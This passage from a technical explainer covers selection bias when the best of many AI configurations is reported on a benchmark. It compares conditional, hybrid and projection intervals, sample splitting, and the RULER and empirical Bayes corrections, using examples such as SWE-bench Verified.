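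These theorems justify the method in principle but give very little information about its accuracy on a particular benchmark. For the running example, the formula from Aronow and Lopatto gives an error bound of 2.7 even if the unknown constant is 1. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. The actual error is probably much smaller, but a developer would have to check it by simulation.

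Deng (2020), in *Slightly Conservative Bootstrap for Maxima of Sums*, suggests increasing c by 1% as a safeguard. Under suitable conditions, the number of items n then only has to be much larger than log K, rather than much larger than a power of log K. In his simulations, the increase raised coverage by about 1 to 3 percentage points. In the running example, it would lower the bottom of the interval by only 0.05 points, but it would also add little coverage, because most of the noise is common to all 20 templates.

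Resampling the items also worked better than normal multipliers in Deng's simulations. *Improved Central Limit Theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions* (2019) gives a likely reason. Resampled items approximately reproduce the skewness of the scores, while normal draws reproduce only their variances and correlations. Right-or-wrong scores are skewed whenever accuracy is far from 50%, so resampling items is the better default on very easy or very hard benchmarks.

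### Small benchmarks and extreme scores

Many benchmarks for advanced skills have few items. Bowyer and colleagues list the AIME mathematics competition with 15 problems, MLE-bench with 75 machine-learning competitions and LiveBench with an average of 55 examples per task. Normal approximations are poor at these sizes even for one configuration. In 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items, with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ordinary interval and the percentile bootstrap both contained the true score too rarely. At 100 items, the ordinary interval's coverage was 92.5%.

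The paper's title warns against using the central limit theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but gives no exact limit because the number needed depends on the problem. More datapoints are needed when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. The ordinary interval extends past 100% when a score is within 16 points of 100% on 20 items, or within 3.7 points on 100 items. At exactly 0% or 100%, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point.

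Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals for one or two models, not for the best of many. Selecting the best score makes the problem at 100% much worse, because the highest of many scores is more likely to be one of the extreme scores at which the formula fails. Suppose each configuration has a true score of 98% on a benchmark of 100 items. Each then has a 13% chance of getting every item right. If a developer tries 20 configurations with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 94%. When that happens, the naive interval is the single point 100%, which excludes the true score, so the interval's coverage is at most 6%.

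Resampling does not fix this, because a configuration that answers every item correctly has a perfect score in every resample. Small benchmarks also make it harder to compare configurations. On 20 items, the results of two templates from the running example differ on fewer than two items on average, and 17% of the time they don't differ at all. Resampling then treats the two templates as identical and understates how much luck can add to the best score.

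Accuracy near 0% or 100% also weakens the theorems for many configurations. When a right-or-wrong score is standardized to variance 1, its largest possible size is 1.5 at a true score of 70% and 9.9 at 99%. With everything else equal, the bound from Aronow and Lopatto would need about 42 times as many items at 99% as at 70% to be equally small. *A scale-free density bound for Gaussian maxima* (2026) gives approximations that can handle many columns with very small variances, which occur when most configurations score close to 0% or 100%.

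For right-or-wrong scores on independent items, a developer can avoid normal approximations by using the Clopper–Pearson interval. It uses exact binomial probabilities, so its coverage is never too low. To adapt it to the best of K configurations, the developer takes the winner's exact upper limit with an error rate of 2.5% and its exact lower limit with an error rate of 2.5% divided by K. The chance that any of the K lower limits is too high is then at most 2.5%, regardless of how the configurations' scores are correlated. The earlier proof therefore still applies, and the interval covers both the highest true score and the winner's own true score.

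If the best of 20 configurations answers all 100 items correctly, the exact interval runs from 93.5% to 100%. For a score of 73.0% on 500 items, the exact interval runs from about 66.5% to 76.8%, and the interval based on resampling runs from 67.6% to 77.0%. The exact interval starts 1.1 points lower mainly because the exact method doesn't account for the correlation between templates.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval over the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for a single configuration, because Clopper–Pearson is usually wider than necessary. For the best of many, Clopper–Pearson has the advantage that its error rate stays below the limit even far out in the tail, where dividing by K places the lower end. Clopper–Pearson does not apply to clustered items or to averages over repeated runs. In their simulations with clustered items, only a Bayesian method that modelled the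 clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

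## How can an interval cover the true score of the chosen configuration?

A team that deploys its winner wants an interval for that configuration's true score, even if another configuration would have been better. The threshold-free interval already covers this target, but it ignores how far the winner finished ahead of the others. The narrower the lead, the more likely it is that the winner needed luck. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) uses the lead to build intervals for the winner's true score. The paper was written for economists who choose among policies, but its method allows for correlated estimates, so it also suits a score matrix.

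### A target that changes with the data

The true score that the interval has to contain depends on which configuration wins, so a 95% guarantee can mean two things. Unconditional coverage means that the interval contains the winner's true score on 95% of all benchmarks, whichever configuration wins. Conditional coverage is stricter because the 95% must hold separately among the benchmarks that A wins, among those that B wins, and so on for every configuration.

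Suppose two templates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.05 points, and A's true score is two standard errors, or 4.1 points, higher than B's. B wins on about 8% of benchmarks. When it does, the naive interval contains B's true score only 80% of the time. When A wins, the interval contains A's true score 96% of the time. Overall coverage is exactly 95%, so the naive interval has the right unconditional coverage but poor coverage conditional on B winning. A symmetry argument like the one for two tied configurations gives 95% whatever the gap, provided that both are equally noisy. With three or more configurations, the unconditional coverage can fail as well.

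Conditional coverage matters when some results never reach the reader. A company might publish a benchmark score only when its own scaffold beats the alternatives. Readers then see only the benchmarks that this scaffold won, so a guarantee that holds on average over all possible winners is of little use to them. Conditional coverage still holds under any filter that depends only on which configuration won. Where such a filter is unlikely, Andrews and colleagues recommend unconditional coverage, because conditional coverage is stricter and can make an interval much wider.

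All of these methods take the choice as given. If a team computes corrected scores for several configurations and then switches to the one with the best corrected score, it has changed the selection rule, and the intervals no longer have their stated coverage.

### Correcting for the win

A configuration wins only if it scores higher than its rivals. Given that it won, its score therefore follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the normal distribution around its true score with everything below the lowest score that would still have won cut off.

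With independent columns, the cut-off is simply the runner-up's score. With shared items, it is lower. If the winner had scored a point less, the benchmark's items would probably have been a little harder, and its rivals would have scored less too. Let w be the winner, and let b_k be the covariance between the scores of k and w, divided by the variance of w's score. For each point that the winner's score falls, rival k's falls by b_k points on average, so the winner's lead shrinks by only 1 − b_k. It would therefore lose to k only after falling by its lead divided by 1 − b_k. The cut-off is set by the rival that would catch up first:

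L = max over k ≠ w of [ x̄_w − (x̄_w − x̄_k)/(1 − b_k) ].

When all columns are equally noisy, b_k is just the correlation ρ. At the running example's correlation of 0.8, each lead counts five times over. (In the general theory a very noisy rival can have b_k above 1, which adds an upper cut-off. This can't happen with right-or-wrong scores from a single run, because b_k is then at most x̄_k/x̄_w.)

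For any candidate true score μ, the chance that a winning score would be at least as high as the observed one is

[ 1 − Φ((x̄_w − μ)/SE) ] / [ 1 − Φ((L − μ)/SE) ].

This chance rises steadily with μ. The 95% interval runs from the μ at which it equals 2.5% to the μ at which it equals 97.5%. The μ at which it equals 50% is the median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, regardless of the true scores. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in an earlier version of *Inference on Winners*, prove that, given which option won, no other estimate with this property is more tightly concentrated around the truth.

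Take the team with a best score of 73.0% on 500 items and a standard error of 2.05 points. The naive interval runs from 69.0% to 77.0%. The conditional interval depends on the runner-up:

| Winner's lead | Cut-off at correlation 0.8 | Median-unbiased estimate | Conditional interval | Conditional interval if columns were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item (0.2 points) | 72.0% | 70.7% | 57.3% to 76.7% | 0% to 75.1% |
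| 3 items (0.6 points) | 70.0% | 72.8% | 67.1% to 77.0% | 47.0% to 76.3% |
| 5 items (1.0 points) | 68.0% | 73.0% | 68.6% to 77.0% | 57.3% to 76.7% |

With a lead of five items and a correlation of 0.8, the correction almost disappears. This is an advantage of the conditional method, because a configuration that is clearly ahead gets nearly the same interval as it would from the naive method.

With a lead of one item, the interval is more than twice as wide as the naive one. A winner with a low true score would be expected to score just above the cut-off, because it can only win narrowly. But that result is almost equally likely for a true score of 65% or 60%, since in both cases nearly all the winning scores would lie just above the cut-off. The data therefore rule out high values but barely limit how low the true score could be. The interval's average length is infinite, so Andrews and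 colleagues compare median lengths.

Narrow leads are common. If all 20 templates in the running example have the same true score, the winner's observed score is about 0.4 points, or two items, above the runner-up's on average. Two or more templates share the top score on roughly one benchmark in five, by a normal approximation. The cut-off then equals the winner's score, and the equation has no solution. The theory excludes this case by assuming a unique winner, which is reasonable for average earnings but not for counts of correct answers.

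The 2021 version gives an example from a fundraising experiment in which a charity sent 50,083 past donors one of 37 letters, most of them offering to match donations on various terms. The best letter raised $1.52 per person and the second best $1.51. The naive interval for the best letter ran from $0.83 to $2.20. The conditional interval ran from −$47.66 to $1.42, with a median-unbiased estimate of −$7.49. Donations can't be negative, so the economists cut the interval off at zero, and a developer could do the same with a benchmark score. But the estimate then becomes $0, which is implausible for a letter that raised money.

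### Projection and the hybrid

A projection interval avoids this problem by covering all the configurations' true scores at once. Let c be the 95th percentile of the largest error in any column, in either direction, measured in that column's standard errors. With probability 95%, every true score is within c standard errors of its observed score, and that includes the winner's. The interval is therefore

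x̄_w ± c · SE.

For independent columns, c is 2.24 with two configurations, 2.80 with ten and 3.28 with 50. In the running example, with 20 templates and a correlation of 0.8, c is about 2.65, and the interval runs from 67.6% to 78.4%.

The projection interval's width doesn't depend on the winner's lead, so it never becomes extremely long, but it also stays wide when one configuration is far ahead. The threshold-free interval has the same lower end and an upper end of 77.0%, so it is the better choice for a configuration chosen for having the highest score. But projection remains valid however the team made its choice, even if cost, speed or a hunch played a part, while the conditional method requires a known selection rule.

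Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid, which divides the permitted 5% error into two parts. It first computes a projection interval with an error rate of only 0.5%. Then it applies the conditional method, also assuming that the winner's true score lies inside this wide interval. The second step uses a level of 0.95/0.995, or about 95.5%, to make up for the 0.5% of cases in which the assumption is false. Overall coverage is between 95% and 95.5%.

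The hybrid interval cannot extend beyond the wide projection interval, which in the running example extends 7.1 points either way, from 65.9% to 80.1%. When the winner leads by one item, the hybrid interval runs from 66.0% to 76.8%, while the conditional interval starts at 57.3%. When the winner leads by five items, the hybrid interval runs from 68.5% to 77.1%, only slightly wider than the naive interval. With a very clear winner, the hybrid interval extends 2.00 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for the naive interval.

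The hybrid interval is still not always the shortest for correlated columns. In the running example, the threshold-free interval is shorter for leads of up to three items, and the hybrid is shorter for larger leads. The hybrid also loses the conditional guarantee. If a much weaker configuration wins by chance, its observed score must be far above its true score, and both the hybrid and projection intervals will usually miss the true score.

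Near a tie, the hybrid interval can also exclude the observed average and have a point estimate far from its middle. In the fundraising experiment, the interval ran from $0.19 to $1.47, but the observed average was $1.52 and the point estimate was $0.20, almost at the bottom of the interval. A user who took the middle of this interval as the most plausible value would be badly misled.

All three methods keep their coverage when true scores are nearly tied. Andrews and colleagues prove that this coverage is uniformly valid in large samples, unlike that of the directional and numerical-derivative intervals. The proof assumes that the number of configurations stays fixed as the benchmark grows, and that no two columns come arbitrarily close to being perfectly correlated. Both assumptions are doubtful for a pool of hundreds of near-identical checkpoints.

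The team can also choose by one score and estimate another, for example by picking the checkpoint with the best average over three benchmarks and computing an interval for that checkpoint's score on one of them. The conditional method then uses the covariance between the score that decided the choice and the score being estimated. If the two scores have independent errors, as when they come from separate sets of items, the interval needs no correction for the selection.

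### What the corrections changed in practice

The main example in *Inference on Winners* is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 per person over the third and fourth years. The US government then tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135. Andrews and colleagues wanted to know whether selection alone could explain the disappointing result.

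They first simulated experiments like JOBSTART. Noise in the estimates exaggerates the differences between sites, so they shrank the observed differences by almost half and used the result as the true effects. The naive estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90% of the time, with a median error of almost $2,000. The naive 95% interval covered that site's true effect less than 82% of the time.

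But when they corrected the actual JOBSTART result, almost nothing changed. The conditional and hybrid estimates differed from the original by at most $3, and their intervals were within about 4% of its length. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that luck had little to do with its win. The projection interval was over 47% longer. The same methods can forecast the result of a follow-up study, by adding the new study's noise, and the forecasts excluded what the 12 sites found. The winner's curse was therefore not the explanation. (The original standard errors are lost, so the economists had to reconstruct them, but the errors would have to be at least 1.72 times larger to change this conclusion.)

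The simulation measures how large selection bias tends to be in a pool of this kind, while the correction is based on the chosen configuration's observed lead. The correction can therefore be small even in a pool where the average bias is large.

The corrections mattered much more in a second application, on neighbourhoods where poor children go on to earn higher incomes. In each of the 50 largest US commuting zones, Andrews and colleagues selected the third of neighbourhoods with the best estimates, and measured their advantage in percentiles of the adult income distribution. The estimated advantage averaged 12.25 percentile points with the naive method, 10.27 with the hybrid and 8.19 with the conditional. The average interval width was 1.13 points for the naive method, 3.58 for the hybrid and 21.46 for the conditional. Selecting a third of a large pool leaves many near-ties at the cutoff,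 which make the conditional intervals much wider.

In the fundraising data, the naive interval's coverage depended on which letter won. The 2021 version resampled the experiment 10,000 times, treating the observed averages as the truth, and 31 of the 37 letters won at least once. The naive interval covered the winner's true average 92% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time when one middling letter won. The conditional and hybrid intervals had about 97% coverage, overall and for each of the 12 most frequent winners. Projection intervals had 100% coverage but were the longest, with a median length of $3.08 compared with $2.52 for the hybrid.

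### Ignoring configurations that could not have won

Projection protects against errors in every column, including those of configurations that had no chance of being chosen. Zrnic and Fithian (2022) proposed a refinement called locally simultaneous inference, which protects only against errors in the columns of configurations that are plausible winners given the data. Andrews and colleagues note that the refinement's intervals can become shorter when there is a clear winner.

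For the best of several scores, it works as follows:

1. Set aside a small part of the error, such as 0.5%, and find a margin q that no column's error exceeds with probability 99.5%.
2. Keep every configuration whose observed score is within 4q of the highest.
3. Compute a projection interval for the winner that allows only for the kept configurations, using the remaining 4.5% of the error.

The margin has to be as large as 4q because errors enter twice. The leader's observed score may be too high by q and the rival's too low by q, so a gap of 2q in the observed scores is compatible with a true tie. On another benchmark, the errors could favour the rival by another 2q. Any configuration that could plausibly win is therefore kept, so the set used in step 3 is large enough whichever of them wins. This generous margin distinguishes the method from the directional procedure, whose threshold κ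 can fail when scores are nearly tied.

The margin is wider than necessary when columns are correlated. In the running example q is 7.1 points, so the method keeps every template within 28 points of the leader. But much of the noise in the scores is common to all the templates and can't affect which one wins. A developer can instead apply the same reasoning to the differences between columns. With probability 99.5%, chance shifts none of the gaps between pairs of the 20 templates by more than about 5.4 points, so the cut-off becomes twice that, about 11 points.

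Even then, the gain is modest. If 18 of the 20 templates trail by more than 11 points, the interval extends 4.5 points either way instead of 5.4. If all 19 other templates do, it extends 4.1 points, close to the naive 4.0. Similar prompts rarely differ by that much, so for a pool of them the method gives roughly the ordinary projection interval. It is more useful for a pool that mixes strong and weak models.

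### More than one winner

A leaderboard reports many selected scores at once. The scores near the top are too high on average, and those near the bottom are too low, because bad luck helped put them there. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to every rank on the leaderboard.

Separate 95% intervals for each rank don't guarantee a 95% chance that all of them are right together. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) studies this problem of selection and multiple testing, including for rules such as keeping every option above a quantile or every statistically significant one. A developer who shortlists the top five prompts, or all those that beat the current one significantly, needs joint coverage if the next decision depends on the whole shortlist. Projection intervals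 provide it because they cover every configuration in the pool at once.

### Choosing on one half of the items and scoring on the other

Sample splitting is much simpler. The team divides the items at random into two halves, picks the configuration with the highest score on the first half and computes an ordinary interval from its score on the second. Luck in the first half can't inflate the score on the second, so the estimate is unbiased for the chosen configuration, and the interval has conditional as well as unconditional coverage. Items from the same cluster have to go in the same half, or the two halves won't be independent. The team also can't have used the second half to search for prompts.

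The method has two drawbacks, the first of which is a wider interval. On 250 items, the standard error in the running example rises from 2.05 to 2.90 points, and the interval extends 5.7 points either way, compared with 5.4 for the projection interval from all 500 items. With independent columns, using half the data widens the interval about as much as projection over ten configurations does, because 1.96 × √2 is 2.77 and c is 2.80. Splitting gives the shorter interval only for larger pools.

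The second drawback is that choosing on half the data leads to worse choices. For the two templates that differ by 1 point and disagree on 42 of 500 items, the weaker one wins on 22% of full benchmarks but 29% of half-size ones, so the average regret rises from 0.22 to 0.29 points. When one template is at 70% and 19 are at 69%, the chance of picking the best falls from about 25% to about 17%. The loss was larger in the JOBSTART simulations, where choosing the site on half the data lowered the chosen site's average true effect by $514, more than a quarter of the effect under full-data selection.

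A team can't avoid the second drawback by deploying the configuration that scores highest on all 500 items and reporting the split-sample interval. That interval is for the configuration that won on the first half, which may be a different one. Even if the two are the same, the interval isn't reliable, because the second half also helped choose the configuration.

Cross-fitting uses all the items to estimate the score. The team picks a winner on each half of the items, scores it on the other half and averages the two scores. The standard error is close to that of a full benchmark. But the two halves may have different winners, so the result estimates the average true score of whatever this selection rule returns on half the items. That may not be the true score of any configuration the team would deploy.

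The usual standard error for cross-fitting is also too small near a tie. Berman and colleagues explain why with two tied, independent treatments. A lucky result for A in the first half makes A more likely to be picked there, and it raises the estimate if A is also picked in the second half. The two scores therefore have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and the variance of their average is 1.32 times what the usual formula gives. If the average is roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval has about 91% coverage.

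Shared items make this much less serious. Only the noise that the columns don't share can affect the choice, so at a correlation of ρ the variance is 1 + (1 − ρ)/π times the usual variance. For ρ = 0.8 that factor is 1.06, and the coverage is about 94%. With 20 tied templates and the same correlation, the factor is 1.04.

### How the methods compared in simulations

Berman and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods. In their main simulations, two treatments were given to separate groups, with 20 to 100 participants in total, and each setting was repeated 20,000 times. They varied the true difference between the treatments from zero to one standard deviation of an individual outcome. They measured regret, as well as each method's bias, mean squared error and coverage for both the winner's true value and the highest true value.

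The best method depended on the target and on the size of the difference between treatments. When the treatments tied, sample splitting had close to the right coverage for both values, while cross-fitting had the least bias but sometimes had too little coverage in small samples. For moderate differences, the hybrid and empirical likelihood had the best coverage. For large differences, the naive interval was good enough. Choosing the treatment with the highest average always gave the lowest regret, because it is the only rule compared that uses all the data to choose and doesn't alter the ranking.

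The paper's assessment of the hybrid is somewhat inconsistent. Its literature review describes the hybrid's intervals as overly conservative in the simulations, yet its recommendations favour the hybrid for moderate differences. With yes-or-no outcomes, however, both the hybrid and sample splitting had too little coverage in small samples because they rely on a normal approximation.

A second set of simulations imitated experiments on Optimizely, a platform where companies test versions of a web page. These simulations had 5,700 visitors, two to ten versions and a typical success rate of 63%, and 82% of the versions had no effect. The hybrid and empirical likelihood both had nearly the right coverage. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few versions, but other corrections matched it as the number grew. Picking the highest observed rate again gave the lowest regret. This setting resembles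 prompt selection more closely than the first does, because most of the candidates tie.

The result on regret also applies to benchmarks, since choosing on fewer items makes a wrong choice more likely whether or not the columns are correlated. The recommendations by size of difference don't apply directly, because they use the difference divided by the standard deviation of one outcome. An effect of 0.2 on this scale is conventionally small, but it would be 9 points for a configuration that solves 70% of items. The difficulty of a choice depends on the gap between the two scores relative to the standard error of their difference. With 100 participants, an effect of 0.2 equals one standard error. In the running example, which has 500 items and correlated columns, one standard error is only 1.3 points.

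The hybrid formula in the study doesn't carry over either, because it puts the cut-off at the runner-up's observed score, which is correct for separate groups. For a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 and a lead of three items, it would put the cut-off at 72.4% instead of 70.0%. The conditional method's median-unbiased estimate would then fall from 72.8% to 68.6%, a correction of more than 4 points when it should be a fraction of a point. A developer who uses ready-made code for these methods therefore has to supply the full covariance matrix of the columns, not just a standard error for each.

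## Can the inflation be estimated and subtracted?

Leaderboards and papers usually report one score per system. Correcting that score for selection means subtracting an estimate of the inflation, whereas an interval can account for selection without a corrected score. Subtracting the estimate can remove most of the inflation when the leading configurations are about equally good, but no correction can be exactly right for every set of true scores, and most make the reported score noisier.

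### Why no correction is always right

Hirano and Porter (2012), in *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals*, proved that no estimator of a quantity with a kink is unbiased in large samples both at the kink and close to it. The highest true score has a kink wherever configurations tie for first, and it is close to a kink when the gaps between the top configurations are about as large as the noise.

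A similar result holds for benchmarks of any size with right-or-wrong items. Suppose template A has a true score of 70% + t and template B has 70% − t. A correction is a rule that assigns a number to each possible score matrix. Its average is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its matrix. These probabilities change smoothly as t passes through zero, so the average does too. But the highest true score is 70% + |t|, which has a corner at zero, so the average can't equal it for every t.

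The theorem also rules out estimators that are too low with exactly some chosen probability, whatever the true scores. The upper end of a confidence interval is meant to be such an estimator, so no method can give an upper limit for the highest true score that is too low on exactly 2.5% of benchmarks at every gap. A method can only keep the rate at or below 2.5%, as the threshold-free interval does. Hirano and Porter suggest a one-sided standard like this as a more realistic aim.

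Fang (2014), in *Optimal Plug-in Estimators of Directionally Differentiable Functionals*, adds that no regular estimator exists either. A regular estimator is one whose scaled error has the same limiting distribution at a tie as at every near-tie. He also notes that trying to remove the bias completely makes the variance grow without limit.

The median-unbiased estimate from the conditional method is not a counterexample, because it estimates the winner's own true score, a target that changes with the data. Even for this target, removing the average bias completely would be impractical. With two equally noisy templates, the winner's average excess over its own true score is proportional to the chance that the two observed scores tie exactly. A developer could therefore remove almost all of the bias by subtracting a large amount when the scores tie and nothing otherwise. For two templates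 that disagree on 42 of 500 items, the right amount is 42 items, or 8.4 points. If the true scores are equal, exact ties occur on about 6.2% of benchmarks, so the average subtraction is 0.52 points, the same as the bias. If the true gap is 1 point, ties occur on 4.6% of benchmarks, and the average subtraction of 0.38 points again matches the bias. This rule is almost unbiased but too impractical to use, because it does nothing on most benchmarks and gives an absurd score on the rest.

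A more useful aim is to keep the error small in the worst case. The table shows the root mean squared error in estimating the highest true score for the running example (20 templates, 500 items and a correlation of 0.8).

| Fixed amount subtracted | Typical error if all 20 tie | Typical error if one is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.55 points | 2.05 points |
| 0.7 points | 2.16 points | 2.16 points |
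| 1.7 points | 1.90 points | 2.67 points |

Subtracting the full 1.7 points works best when the templates are tied and worst when one is clearly better. Balancing the two cases means subtracting less than half as much. With only two equally noisy templates, the best balance is to subtract nothing. The mean squared error of the higher score is then SE² minus the product of the true gap and the bias, so it is never larger than that of a single score.

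A correction that adapts to the data can do better than a fixed one, by subtracting more when the observed scores are close together.

### How RULER estimates the inflation

Xu and colleagues developed a correction of this kind for leaderboards and called it RULER, for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. It applies the m-out-of-n bootstrap in four steps:

1. Draw m of the n items with replacement, keeping all the configurations' results on each item together. The default is m = n^0.9, or 268 items out of 500.
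2. Rank the configurations by their scores on these items and find the winner.
3. Take that configuration's score in the resample and subtract its own score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/n). The result is the adjustment to subtract from the top score.

At 500 items, the factor in step 4 is 0.73.

Step 3 subtracts the resample winner's original score from its score in the resample, so the correction estimates how far the winner's observed score exceeds its own true score. Subtracting the best score on the original benchmark instead would estimate how far the winner's observed score exceeds the highest true score of any configuration. Berman and colleagues test both versions for their bootstrap corrections.

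RULER repeats the calculation for second place, third place and so on. The adjustment can be negative for the lower places in a group of equally good models. Each adjustment applies to a leaderboard position rather than a particular model, so Xu and colleagues keep the original order even if the adjusted scores would change it.

Their theorem assumes a fixed number of models grouped into tiers. Models in the same tier have exactly the same true score, and the gaps between tiers don't shrink. The items must be independent draws. As n grows, m and the number of resamples must also grow without limit, while m/n shrinks to zero. Under these conditions, RULER removes the main part of the inflation, and the remaining expected bias shrinks faster than 1/√n.

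The proof compares the observed gaps between models' scores with the noise in a resample, which is proportional to 1/√m. Gaps within a tier come only from luck and are proportional to 1/√n, so they become negligible relative to that noise. Gaps between tiers stay fixed while the noise shrinks. The resamples therefore keep the tiers in order and rank the models within each tier by luck alone, as new benchmarks would.

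This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because the theorem applies to one fixed set of true scores at a time and its tiers exclude near-ties. Xu and colleagues call the assumption that models have identical true scores a "deliberate modeling idealization."

The theorem also describes very large benchmarks. If the noise is normal and the configurations are all tied and equally correlated, the average adjustment equals the true inflation divided by √(1 + m/n). At 500 items, the default removes 81% of the inflation, compared with 71% for the ordinary bootstrap. In the running example, RULER would subtract about 1.4 of the 1.7 points. As the number of items grows, the share removed by the default approaches 100% very slowly, reaching only 87% at 100,000 items.

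### How well the adjustment works

Xu and colleagues first tested RULER on 14 benchmarks by splitting each one at random into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the models and computed the adjustments on one half, then scored the same models on the other. Before the adjustment, the top model's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by an average of 2.38 points. After it, the difference was 0.73 points. At positions two to five, the adjustment reduced the error by roughly half. (They averaged the signed errors within each benchmark before taking the size, so the figures measure bias and not the error in a single split.)

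These errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards, because a benchmark with half the items has about 1.4 times the inflation. The errors also vary considerably around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, the error at the top fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following items, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, so much of the inflation remained. On the 50 items of Tau2 Airline, a test of customer-service agents, the adjustment of 5.94 points was larger than the measured inflation of 4.35. RULER subtracted too much from the top score on five of the 14 benchmarks. The 200 splits of a benchmark reuse the same items, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do on new items.

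A simulation gave Xu and colleagues known true scores to compare with. They fitted a model to the SWE-bench Verified results in which each entry has an ability and each item has a difficulty that affects all the entries. From it they generated 100 artificial benchmarks, each with 173 entries and 472 items, and tried four corrections on the winner's score:

| Correction | Remaining bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
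|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| RULER | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The sample-splitting correction measures how much the top score falls from one half of the benchmark to the other, averages this drop over 200 splits and rescales it to the full benchmark. It left almost no bias, but its adjustments varied more from benchmark to benchmark than RULER's, so its typical error was higher. The methods differ far more in bias than in typical error, because most of the error in a corrected score is ordinary sampling noise. RULER adds to that noise, but the figures imply that it raised the error's standard deviation only from about 1.4 to 1.5 points while removing 1.2 points of bias.

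### The risk of overcorrection

RULER can make the estimate less accurate when one configuration is well ahead. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 items. The better model almost always scored higher, so the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18 points on average. With true scores of 50% and 50.5%, RULER reduced the inflation from 1.23 to 0.22 points.

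A normal approximation for two equally noisy configurations, with the default m at 500 items, shows that RULER subtracts too little when the true gap is below about 0.8 standard errors of the difference and too much when it is above. For two templates from the running example, that threshold is about 1 point. RULER overcorrects most at a gap of about 2.6 points, where it subtracts 0.21 points on average instead of 0.07.

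Smaller resamples make this trade-off more extreme. With m = n^0.6, or 41 items out of 500, the average adjustment left only 0.05 points of bias for the nearly tied models but took 0.82 points off the clear winner's score. Xu and colleagues compared 11 exponents in simulations with 2 to 100 models. When all the models tied, smaller exponents were better, and with 100 models the typical error of the default exponent, 0.9, was around 50% above the lowest. When the true scores were spread out, exponents between 0.7 and 1 were best. The default's typical error was within 8% of the lowest unless all the models tied.

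The choice of exponent can therefore change the estimate itself. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment ranges from 1.12 points at an exponent of 0.9 to 1.91 at 0.4. For pooled LiveBench, which has a clear leader, it ranges from 0.12 to 2.58. On all 14 benchmarks, the default gave the smallest adjustment of the six exponents tried, so it is the cautious choice for anyone worried about subtracting too much.

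### What the adjustments are on real leaderboards

The adjustment to the top score was above 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The number of items explains much of the variation, but not all of it:

| Benchmark | Items | Entries | Top score | Adjustment (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
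| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

Tau2 Telecom has few items, but its adjustment is small because one model is clearly ahead and scores close to 100%. This adjustment was calculated by treating the items as independent. When Xu and colleagues let the items in each of the benchmark's three categories vary together, it rose to 1.05 points.

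The SWE-bench Verified figures come from a February 2026 snapshot. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, so RULER applied the average of the first- and second-place adjustments to both, which lowered their scores to 78.3%. In the resamples, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26.4% of the time.

RULER forms tiers from these resampled ranks. It gives each entry an interval that contains the central 80% of its ranks, then works down the leaderboard and adds entries to the leading tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 entries qualified, and all their intervals included sixth place. The size of the tier depends heavily on the settings. With 99% intervals, it grows to 29 entries. If the items from each of the 12 software repositories vary together, it shrinks to four, although the adjustment hardly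 changes.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of these increases were smaller than 0.90 points. Xu and colleagues argue that a confident claim to a new record needs a lead larger than the estimated inflation, but such a lead is not enough on its own. The old record was probably inflated too, and whether we can tell that one entry is better than another depends on the noise in the difference between their scores. If two entries with scores near 79% disagree on about 82 of the 500 items, as Wang's rule predicts, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. A lead of 0.9 points is half a standard error, and even a comparison chosen in advance would need a lead of about 3.6 points to be statistically significant.

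Xu and colleagues estimate that, if the leaders are tied, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 items to reduce the inflation to half a point and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

Empirical Bayes shrinkage uses the spread of the whole pool to judge how much of a high score is luck. It treats the true scores as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the observed scores and pulls each score towards the pool's average. In the version that Berman and colleagues test, the corrected score is

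w · x̄_k + (1 − w) · A, with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where A is the average of all the observed scores and τ² is the estimated variance of the true scores. If the true scores differ much more than the noise, w is close to 1 and the score barely moves. If nearly all the observed spread could be noise, w is close to 0.

When the assumed distribution is right, selection requires no further correction. The formula gives the expected true score given the observed scores, and those scores already determine which configuration came first. The impossibility result still holds, because the corrected score is right only on average over many pools from the same distribution. The corrected score is too low for a configuration that really is far better than the rest.

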